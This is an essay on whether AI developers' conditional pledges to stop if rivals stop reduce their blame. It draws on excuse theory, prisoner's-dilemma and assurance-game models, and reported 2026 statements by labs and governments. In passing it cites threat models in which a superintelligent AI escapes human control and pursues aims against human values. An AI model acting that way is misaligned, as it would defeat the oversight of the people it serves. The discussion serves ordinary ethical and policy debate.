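# Whether willingness to stop if rivals stop reduces responsibility for building dangerous AI

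## What a conditional pledge claims and what it means to be less to blame

A conditional pledge is a public statement by an AI developer or a government that it would stop or slow its work on advanced AI if named rivals did the same. These pledges usually come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI systems at or near the most capable current level, and they generally keep training in the meantime. In September 2026, the heads of several competing American firms spoke in favor of a slower pace, as the economists Fudenberg and Koh record in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Governments can reason the same way about other governments.

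Taken literally, a conditional pledge is a forecast that the speaker would willingly stop if rivals did. It often comes with a moral claim: "we would stop if they did, so do not blame us for going on". That moral claim could be false even if the forecast is true.

The question only arises because many people think advanced AI could do enormous harm. Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) say such a system might escape human control and pursue aims at odds with human values. They cite data on more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale, and they settle on 15% as the risk of catastrophe in a race. These are opinions about something nobody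 has observed, and Roussel and colleagues warn that the studies behind them carry significant uncertainty. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) add that a race between states could provoke a war before anyone finishes, and that whoever controlled the winning system might overturn democracy at home. If training a frontier system carried almost no danger, a developer would need no defence for doing it, and an offer to stop would have little point.

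### The argument in premises

Written out, the defence goes roughly like this:

1. A reciprocal stop, in which the rivals stop together on the same terms, would be better than everyone carrying on.
2. A unilateral stop, in which one developer stops whatever the others do, would achieve little or would make matters worse.
3. The rival will not stop.
4. We would stop if it did.
5. So we are less to blame for carrying on.

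Blame appears only in the conclusion, so the argument needs a further principle to connect it to the premises. That principle might tie blame to the harm a person could have prevented, or to what the person would have done in better circumstances. These two principles rely on different premises. The first three premises describe the world, and they would be just as true of a developer that intended to race no matter what. If they are enough to establish the conclusion, then willingness to stop is irrelevant, and the argument reduces blame just as much for the cynical racer as for the reluctant one. If willingness does matter, the argument needs a reason why an untested disposition should change our judgment of what the developer is doing now.

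Calling a willing developer "less to blame" can also mean two things. It can mean that the developer is less to blame than one that does the same work but would refuse any deal, or, much more boldly, that it is hardly to blame at all. A listener who accepts the first claim can easily end up accepting the second.

### What "responsible" can mean

Causal responsibility is having helped to bring something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame notes that people blame hurricanes in this sense, and that philosophers mostly set it aside. The encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility* entry shows why with an example in which someone flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect, and so may not deserve blame for it. This example does little to excuse frontier developers, since a pledge to stop on safety grounds is evidence that the speaker knows about the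 danger.

Blameworthiness differs from wrongness in being a feature of the agent rather than the act, and it depends on the agent's reasons, knowledge and choices as well as on what the agent did. Kelly, in *What Is an Excuse?*, compares a thief who is desperate for money to treat a sick child with a thief who steals for fun. Both act wrongly, but most people would blame the first less. Criminal courts make a similar distinction when they decide guilt first and hear about the defendant's circumstances at sentencing.

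Someone who is barely to blame for a harm can still have a duty to repair it. In *Excuse without Exculpation* (2020), the philosopher Paulina Sliwa includes among such duties acknowledging the wrong, explaining it, apologising and making amends. In her earlier article *The Power of Excuses*, a housemate with soapy hands drops a mug that someone else treasured. The housemate was careful and didn't know the mug was special, but still owes an apology and perhaps a replacement, whereas a housemate who never touched the mug owes neither. So a developer with an excellent excuse might still owe something to the people it exposed to danger. After the worst outcome, nobody would be left to compensate, so the developer would have to fulfil any such duty while the danger is still only a risk.

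### Justification, excuse and mitigation

A justification is a reason that makes an act right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that the act was wrong but gives a reason why they deserve less blame, or none. Sliwa quotes J. L. Austin's example of someone who drops a tea-tray. "There was a wasp" is an excuse, while "An emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification, because the crash headed off something worse.

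An excuse mitigates when it lowers blame without removing it. Suppose you promised a friend a cake but didn't bake it because you had to look after an ill toddler. On Sliwa's account, you still owe a sincere apology, though not an extra pan of brownies, and your friend may be disappointed but not furious. She proposes that being more or less to blame is a matter of how much a wrong changes what the wrongdoer owes, what others may reasonably feel, and how far they may withdraw trust or help. If a developer were less to blame in this sense, the public would be entitled to annoyance where it might have been entitled to outrage, and employees or regulators would have weaker grounds for treating the company as untrustworthy.

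Not everyone accepts that excuses come in degrees. Sliwa lists several philosophers who think an excuse removes blame altogether, and R. Jay Wallace goes further, holding that an excuse shows the person violated no obligation. If they are right, the modest version of the pledge's moral claim can't be called an excuse. But ordinary practice seems to favour Sliwa. People say "I was anxious about something at home" and "I'm sorry I snapped at you" together, and the apology would make little sense if the excuse had already removed all the blame.

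A developer could offer its pledge under any of these headings:

| Offered as | What the developer is claiming |
| --- | --- |
| Justification | Since the rival will not stop, carrying on is the right thing to do. |
| Full excuse | Carrying on is wrong, but the rival's refusal left us no real choice, so we deserve no blame. |
| Mitigation | Carrying on is wrong and we could stop, but we deserve less blame than a developer that would refuse any deal. |

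These are rival defences, because a justification denies the wrong that an excuse admits. Willingness to stop adds almost nothing to the justification. If carrying on is right because a lone stop would hand the lead to someone reckless, it is also right for a developer who would never stop. Willingness looks most useful as mitigation, where the question is what the act reveals about the agent. Even there, *The Power of Excuses* gives some grounds for caution. It argues that an excuse shows that the wrongdoer had a morally adequate intention at the moment of acting, and that a good general disposition is not enough. Someone who has betrayed a secret is not excused by being usually discreet. A willingness to stop under other conditions looks more like general discretion than like an excuse such as a slip of the tongue.

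### Whether a company or a state can be to blame at all

All of this assumes that developers and governments can be blamed, which some people find strange. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives three conditions for being fit to bear responsibility. The agent must be able to make moral judgments about its choices and act on them, have the relevant information or reasonable access to it, and have control over its choices. He argues that a suitably organised company or state can meet all three, while a crowd of pedestrians can't. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but nobody bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the harm. Individualists reply that only human beings can be responsible, even if their combined blame is less than the harm seems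 to call for. They can still ask whether a conditional pledge makes the executives and ministers who take the decisions less to blame.

### Two developers

A hypothetical example with specific, invented numbers makes the premises easier to test. In it, developers A and B are the only two companies near the frontier, and the risk of catastrophe depends on which of them continue development.

| What the developers do | Risk of catastrophe |
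| --- | --- |
| Both carry on | 10% |
| One stops | 9% |
| Both stop | 2% |

If one developer stops alone, the risk falls by one percentage point, and it falls by another seven if the other developer then stops too. In this case, a unilateral stop "achieves little". It "makes matters worse" in a variant where A is the more careful developer and the risk rises to 11% if A stops alone, because B then leads.

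When a speaker says that stopping alone would make matters worse, "worse" may mean worse for the speaker. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If those leaders consider Chinese dominance exactly as bad as a loss of control that threatens human survival, they will build it. For humanity as a whole, the two outcomes are hardly equal, so a government could sincerely believe that stopping alone makes matters worse while most of the world's people had reason to disagree.

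### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Game theorists have two standard models for a situation in which both sides would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whether or not the other stops. In an assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, each side does better by matching the other, racing if the rival races and stopping if the rival stops. An outcome is stable if neither side gains by changing course alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one stable outcome, the joint race. The assurance game has two, a joint race and a joint stop, and both sides prefer the joint stop.

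A developer that pledges to stop if its rivals stop is in effect claiming to be in an assurance game, where each developer prefers to stop if the others do. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would break the pledge as soon as its rivals complied.

The risk figures don't settle which game A and B are playing. Take the first set of figures. If A cared about nothing except the risk, it would stop regardless: its stop takes the risk from 10% to 9% if B carries on, and from 9% to 2% if B has stopped. It would have no use for a condition. For the pledge to describe A truthfully, A must have something to lose by stopping, such as revenue or influence. Let A value that loss as equivalent to *d* percentage points of catastrophe risk, and suppose for simplicity that *d* is the same whatever B does, and the same for B. Then:

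- If *d* is below 1, A stops even while B carries on.
- If *d* is between 1 and 7, A carries on while B does and stops if B stops. This is the assurance game, and A's pledge is true.
- If *d* is between 7 and 8, A carries on even after B has stopped, though it would still prefer both to stop. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
- If *d* is above 8, A prefers the race to a joint stop.

On these figures, a developer that makes the pledge truthfully won't give up its revenue or influence to reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, but would do so for seven. That is slightly embarrassing, though it may be defensible. The variant reflects better on A. Even with *d* at zero, A carries on while B does, because stopping alone would raise the risk to 11%, and it stops if B stops. A purely public-spirited developer could therefore make a conditional pledge in the variant, but would have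 no reason to make one on the original figures.

Researchers disagree about which game resembles the real race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treated safe development as a collective action problem in which competition pushes companies towards risks they would rather not take. They thought cooperation was more likely where companies trust each other and where a company loses little if it holds back and others don't. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, classes capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman argue for the assurance game because they think a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that no informed state would want to run it alone. Roussel and colleagues think the answer depends on how bad each state thinks a loss of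 control would be, compared with the prize for winning. Their model also includes a case in which the leader pauses out of fear while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that the outcome depends on risk in a model of two firms that care only about profit, where a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At middling levels, both racing and pacing are possible, and when the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. The model is stylised and nobody knows the real parameters, but it gives some reason to question a developer that rates the danger very high and also says that competition obliges it to race. Both claims could hold if firms can hide their internal progress for a while, which Fudenberg and Koh find makes pacing harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues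 similarly that reciprocal restraint between states works only if each side can act in time once the other secretly advances.

Suppose A and B have both made the pledge and both mean it. In an assurance game, that should nearly solve the problem. Katzke and Futerman note that if one side credibly commits to stopping if the other does, the other has reason to commit as well. But they rate a bare public statement as a fairly weak commitment, since a side that breaks it loses little except credibility. If A and B nonetheless carry on, each citing the other, then "the rival will not stop" is true of both only in the sense that neither will stop first. They lack trust, or a way to check on each other, and each could work to fix that without stopping alone.

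## What AI developers and governments have said they would do

In the example of developers A and B, both had made the same clear pledge. Real developers and governments have been much less tidy. A few have promised to stop whatever their rivals do, others only expect that they would stop under certain conditions, and some well-publicised calls for a slowdown contain no promise to stop at all. The statements fall roughly into four kinds:

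- a promise to stop regardless of what rivals do
- a promise to stop unless rivals carry on
- willingness to stop if all the others do
- a wish that stopping together were possible

Other people can hold a speaker to one of these statements only if they know who has to stop, what counts as stopping, who checks, who decides whether the condition is met, and whether the speaker faces any penalty for breaking its word. Most of the statements leave at least two of these unspecified.

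### Promises to stop regardless of rivals

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the oldest of these promises in its 2018 charter. It committed to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that is closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The campaign group Stop The AI Race describes the promise more broadly, as a commitment to stop competing if another lab is closer. The charter names nobody outside OpenAI to decide which projects qualify. The clause also works the opposite way from a pledge to stop if rivals stop, because OpenAI would stop when a rival was ahead and still going, and would have no reason under the clause to act if a rival stopped.

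In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain that the AI would be safe, as Semafor described it. The trigger was whether the model had reached the threshold, regardless of what competitors did. But because this was a company policy, Anthropic could drop the commitment, and it did so in less than three years.

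Both companies made new statements of this kind on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, but also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they concluded that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same. Taken literally, this doesn't depend on what rivals do, so OpenAI would hold back even if someone else went ahead.

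But it would be hard to catch OpenAI breaking that commitment. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would verify that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They propose defining the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs, and OpenAI calculates its own figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

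In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), made a similar promise in parentheses. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends on what Anthropic believes, which only Anthropic can judge. The 2023 policy at least required the company to compare a model with a threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would notice that safe development had become impossible, and then stop.

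### Promises with an escape clause

Anthropic replaced its 2023 promise in February 2026. A board member wrote that the company was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and Semafor also quotes an executive telling TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise therefore no longer applies in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest, but only when the company is far enough ahead that pausing would do it little harm.

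In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which protections its most dangerous models need, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This is more a promise about precautions than about stopping, but a developer that must have certain safeguards before it goes further is in effect promising to wait for them. The clause allows OpenAI to shorten that wait if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

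A promise to stop unless rivals carry on differs from a willingness to stop if rivals stop. The difference matters when developer A can't tell whether developer B has stopped. If A promised to stop unless B carries on, A should stop and stay stopped until it has evidence that B is still at work. If A is willing to stop only once B has verifiably stopped, A may carry on until it has evidence that B has stopped. Developers can hide training runs fairly easily, so the evidence might never come, and A could stay stopped or carry on indefinitely, depending on its commitment. Under Anthropic's policy of February 2026, even a rival that is plainly carrying on releases Anthropic from its commitment only if the rival is ahead or close enough behind.

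### Willingness to stop if the others do

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he said. He then described his old dream of an international collaboration, like the physics laboratory CERN, for the final steps to AGI.

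But Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards (quoted from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). This condition is much broader than Chang's question, which was about companies. She had also asked what he would advocate, not what Google DeepMind would do, and he might sincerely argue for a pause but fail to persuade Google's parent company.

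Amodei was also at Davos. According to Stop The AI Race, he said that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only people in the race. Two people could presumably coordinate directly, so the remark is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in the actual race, which has at least four large American developers and several Chinese ones.

Stop The AI Race wanted a firmer commitment. It called a march through San Francisco for 27 June 2026 with the single demand that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier AI development if every other lab does the same. The organisers addressed the demand to Hassabis, Amodei and Altman by name, and planned a route past the offices of OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI.

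Earlier that month, Anthropic had come fairly close to meeting the demand. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how much of its AI development the company now delegates to Claude. They say this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. They think it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing down or temporarily pausing. If developers could verify that others around the world had really stopped or slowed, and that no bad actor could use the slowdown to jump ahead in secret, Favaro and Clark write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", so long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

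This is the most detailed conditional pledge from a frontier developer, but it is a forecast ("we expect") rather than a promise, and a slowdown alone would satisfy it. Its condition is also demanding, since Anthropic says a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that this is not close. Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and the equipment has many other uses. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification is possible in principle, but such arrangements took decades to build. They also say that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they don't specify any of these themselves.

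Anthropic committed its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, to working with others on the verification systems that a pause would need. A developer whose pledge depends on a condition nobody can yet meet looks better if it is also trying to make that condition achievable.

By November, Amodei was calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. Only the worry about authoritarian states would disappear if everyone stopped together. The other two reasons apply equally to a reciprocal stop and a unilateral one, and if they are decisive, Anthropic would continue even after its rivals had stopped. thezvi thinks Amodei is discussing an American pause that China does not join, and complains that Amodei has never said whether a pause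 including every relevant party would be desirable. The November essay may be compatible with the temporary, verified slowdown Anthropic described in June, but it is hard to reconcile with reading the June statement as an offer to pause.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work. It stopped alone and for its own reasons, which falls well short of Anthropic's condition that several companies in several countries stop together and check on each other. OpenAI has the same difficulty, since it says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Two developers that both want common standards could therefore each hold back for a while without giving the other a reason to stop.

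### Asking for the option, and "pacing" instead of stopping

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the American government. They wrote that industry, government and society might need the option to gain more time, but that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. So they asked the government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

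The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Several of them direct the research that they would like to be able to slow. However, the text does not commit anyone to using the tools once they exist, and it does not define pacing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers produce AI above a specified level of capability within a given jurisdiction. By that definition, pacing could mean a delay of a few weeks or of years.

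Amodei turned the phrase into a plan in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says outright that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
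2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and with due attention to verification.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, but the other two steps depend on other people. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if the Americans slowed by more. American companies could therefore slow down together by more than their lead only if China slowed as well. Estimates of the lead differ, and thezvi thinks it is larger than Amodei does.

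Three rivals replied within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis thought the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed working through. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. His was the only one of the three replies to commit a company to anything. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reproduces his post in full.

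None of them offered to stop. Altman wrote afterwards that pacing does not mean stopping, and that progress would still be rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be". The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* also quotes him as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and reports his view that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. At least on paper, his position differs from the usual defence of carrying on. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that in October he took OpenAI's staff through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, though agreement among all the frontier developers was still some way off.

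Anthropic made its first numerical commitment on pacing in the November essay. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of later ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment, which Amodei calls an experiment and a "first small step". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei himself recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, and that it has delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks.

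The 14-day wait is a small unilateral slowdown because it doesn't depend on rivals. The evaluation group METR might be able to check compliance, since it agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. thezvi doubts the labs are giving evaluators all the access they promised, partly because the labs have trade secrets to protect.

The main statements compare as follows:

| Statement | Who must stop or slow | What that means | Who verifies and who judges | How firmly it binds |
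| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's policy of 2023 | Anthropic alone | No further training of a model past the threshold without assured safety | Anthropic judges | Company policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | All the big AI companies, and in his caveat the whole world | Pausing the development of bigger models | He named nobody | A spoken answer |
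| Stop The AI Race's demand, June 2026 | Every frontier lab | Pausing frontier development | The organisers named nobody | Would be a public commitment |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Several labs at or near the frontier, in several countries | Slowing down or a temporary pause | Systems that do not yet exist, and no named judge | A forecast of its own conduct |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nobody yet | Having the tools to pace automated AI development | Part of what the signatories want someone to develop | A request to the American government |
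| Amodei, September 2026 | Frontier companies in democracies, then other countries | Slower progress without a halt | Embedded evaluators verify | Anthropic committed only to the evaluators |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI, and ideally every lab | Never building superintelligence that escapes human control | No named verifier | A published statement with no penalty |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November 2026 | Anthropic alone | 14 days without using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Possibly METR, but Anthropic judges which models count | A voluntary experiment |

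### Governments

No company can meet a condition that covers several countries without help from governments. Amodei's September essay ranked possible agreements between governments by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He ranked "full pacing, or even 'pause'" as the hardest, and this is the kind of agreement that would satisfy a conditional pledge to stop.

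American officials have not committed to pausing AI development if rivals do. In May 2025, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. He did not say that the United States would pause if China did.

President Trump refused when the companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", the blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. At the end of the month, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that he had renewed the refusal. His remarks suggest that he wants to win, and would want to even if China proposed a truce. A government that regretted having to race could instead say that it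 would stop if the other side did.

China also responded with hostility in public, though it was rejecting Amodei's plan, which combines slower progress at home with tighter restrictions on the advanced chips China can buy. Alberto writes that Xi Jinping called the plan a "Cold War playbook", but doesn't say where or when. He also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development and shut the country out of global AI governance. A government could object to all of this and still favour a reciprocal stop on equal terms, so these reactions are poor evidence of what China would do if offered one.

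The two governments have agreed to talk. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote. The channel could eventually help with the trust and verification that a reciprocal stop needs, but it does not commit either side to stopping. When Anthropic made its June statement, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that no treaty obliges rival companies or governments to accept the same limits at the same time.

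None of these American or Chinese statements is a promise to stop if the other side does. A government that continues development and cites its rival as the reason therefore has some evidence that the rival has not agreed to stop. But it must first say that it would stop if its rival did before it can also claim that it would have stopped.

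## Whether it matters that a rival would build it anyway

"If we don't build it, someone else will" is a simpler defence than "we would have stopped if they had". It is a version of the no-difference argument, which holds that an act is not wrong, or is less wrong, because the same harm would have happened without it. Things can go badly if enough people act in a certain way, even though no one person's act seems to make a difference. Kagan (2011) describes this general pattern as a puzzle even for people who judge acts by their results.

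Suppose developer A is willing to stop if developer B does, but B is going to carry on. If B's system will expose everyone to the same danger whatever A does, A can claim that its own work leaves nobody worse off. This argument doesn't depend on A's willingness to stop, so if it works, it also excuses a developer that would refuse every deal. A's pledge can't fix the argument if it fails, because what A would do if B stopped doesn't change how much danger A's work adds while B carries on.

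The original figures don't quite fit the no-difference argument, because one developer stopping alone lowers the risk from 10% to 9%. The argument would fit better if the risk stayed at 10% when only one developer stopped and fell to 2% when both did. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the one-point reduction in the original figures amounts to about 80 million fewer expected deaths. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit warns against ignoring small chances when the stakes are this high. He imagines engineers who disregard any one-in-a-million chance that a reactor component will fail catastrophically on a given day. With enough components and reactors, a catastrophe happens fairly soon. "When the stakes are very high, no chance, however small, should be ignored," he writes. A developer that thinks stopping alone would lower the risk by a whole percentage point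 therefore can't use the no-difference argument. It would have to argue instead that stopping is too great a sacrifice.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known example of this argument is the story of George, which the philosopher Bernard Williams invented for his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). According to the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't easily find work. His health is poor, and the strain of his wife's having to work is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he replies that the job won't go away if George refuses it, and that the next candidate has no scruples and would pursue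 the research with more zeal.

According to the Williams passage in Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"*, George should accept under utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, because his family gains and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams thought this reasoning was inadequate. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) gives two of his reasons, that utilitarianism makes us responsible for what other people do and that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep their integrity. If George refuses, the zealous chemist is mainly responsible for what that chemist goes on to make.

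Developer A resembles George in the variant where A is the more careful developer and stopping alone raises the risk to 11%. If someone says that stopping would make A responsible for B's recklessness, A can reply with Williams's objection. But the objection doesn't show that A should stop. An extra percentage point of catastrophic risk is a lot of risk to impose on other people for the sake of A's integrity, and they might reasonably prefer the careful developer to stay in the lead.

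George's reluctance matters in the story because he would do the research less zealously than his replacement, so the world would get slightly fewer weapons. If he hated chemical warfare but worked just as hard as the zealot, the world would be no better off than if he had refused. A reluctant AI developer's attitude likewise makes a difference only if it changes the work. By definition, such a developer stays at or near the frontier, so its reluctance can't slow progress much and would have to make its systems safer instead.

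### The bandits and the beans

Two years after Williams, Jonathan Glover examined the argument in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". The essay, cited here in its Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003), begins with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but adds, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover worries that if this is a good defence, hardly any act is indefensible, because somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or police torturer.

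Glover separates the claim that my act makes hardly any difference from the claim that it makes none. Against the first claim, he tells a story about a village where 100 unarmed people are sitting down to lunch. A hundred hungry, armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's meal. A week later they want to do it again but have developed scruples. One of them points out that each plate holds 100 beans and that nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers lose 10,000 beans, just as they did the first time, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

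Glover's principle of divisibility holds that when a harm comes in degrees, a tiny contribution counts as a fraction of that harm rather than as zero. If it takes a hundred acts like mine to produce a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of it. So each bandit is responsible for one lunch in each raid. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), notes from an ethics class, records a student's doubt about how far this principle extends. Everyone in Los Angeles adds to the smog, but each person's fraction may be too small to show that anyone is doing wrong. The doubt applies less to frontier developers, because there are so few of them.

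The principle doesn't cover every case, though. An election has a sharp line between winning and losing, and Glover accepts that a vote that doesn't tip the result makes no difference to who wins. An AI catastrophe likewise either happens or doesn't, and if one uncontrollable system is enough to cause it, a second adds nothing. But the chance of catastrophe can rise gradually, with every careless shortcut and every month of lost safety research. A's work is like taking beans if it slightly raises that chance, and like a superfluous vote if B's system would cause the disaster anyway.

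Glover rejects the popular reply to "it makes no difference" that asks "what if everyone did that?" He reports an argument by the philosopher David Lyons that the question has to include everything about the act that affects its consequences. So we should ask what would happen if every scientist took a weapons job *whenever an equally qualified scientist would otherwise take it*. Nothing would change, so the question doesn't rebut the original claim. Leaving out what other people will do can also produce dreadful advice. A state in a nuclear stand-off that asked only whether everyone should disarm might disarm alone and be destroyed. Developer A could make the same complaint about critics who tell it to act as it would want every developer to act.

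Glover thinks side effects are a more promising reason to refuse. The weapons scientist could do useful work elsewhere that his replacement might not have done. Taking the job would also make weapons research more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, while refusing on principle would make it less so and let him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and plans to work as slowly as he can without being sacked, the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover grants that these effects won't always justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might weigh them all and still find that he should accept. Glover's example of someone whose refusal people would notice is Bertrand Russell, and a frontier developer is much closer to Russell's position than to the obscure scientist's.

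### Two shooters

In the hardest version of the argument, A's stopping alone really would change nothing. Parfit describes a similar case, in which X and Y shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Given that the other also shoots, neither one's shot makes a difference. Parfit counts an act as harming someone only if the person would otherwise have been better off, so by his definition neither X nor Y harms the man. If only the effects of single acts mattered, neither would have done anything wrong, which is absurd.

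He responds that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong if it belongs to "a set of acts that together harm other people". X and Y act wrongly because together they kill the man. In the pure case, A and B together add eight percentage points of risk, though neither could remove any of it alone. The fact that B would carry on therefore doesn't clear A of wrongdoing, any more than Y's bullet clears X.

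Holding a group responsible for a harm requires a rule for who belongs to the group. The man would have lived if X and Y had both acted differently. He would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is innocent, so the rule must exclude him. Parfit's rule assigns a joint harm to the smallest group whose members would have prevented it by all acting differently.

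That rule could be used to defend the conditional pledge. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks the victim into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then saves a third person's life by doing something that also kills the victim at once, without pain. Y does this because the victim is about to die anyway, and would have left him alone if X hadn't poisoned him. The victim would therefore have lived if X had acted differently, so the "group" responsible for his death consists of X alone. Parfit thinks Y did what he ought to do.

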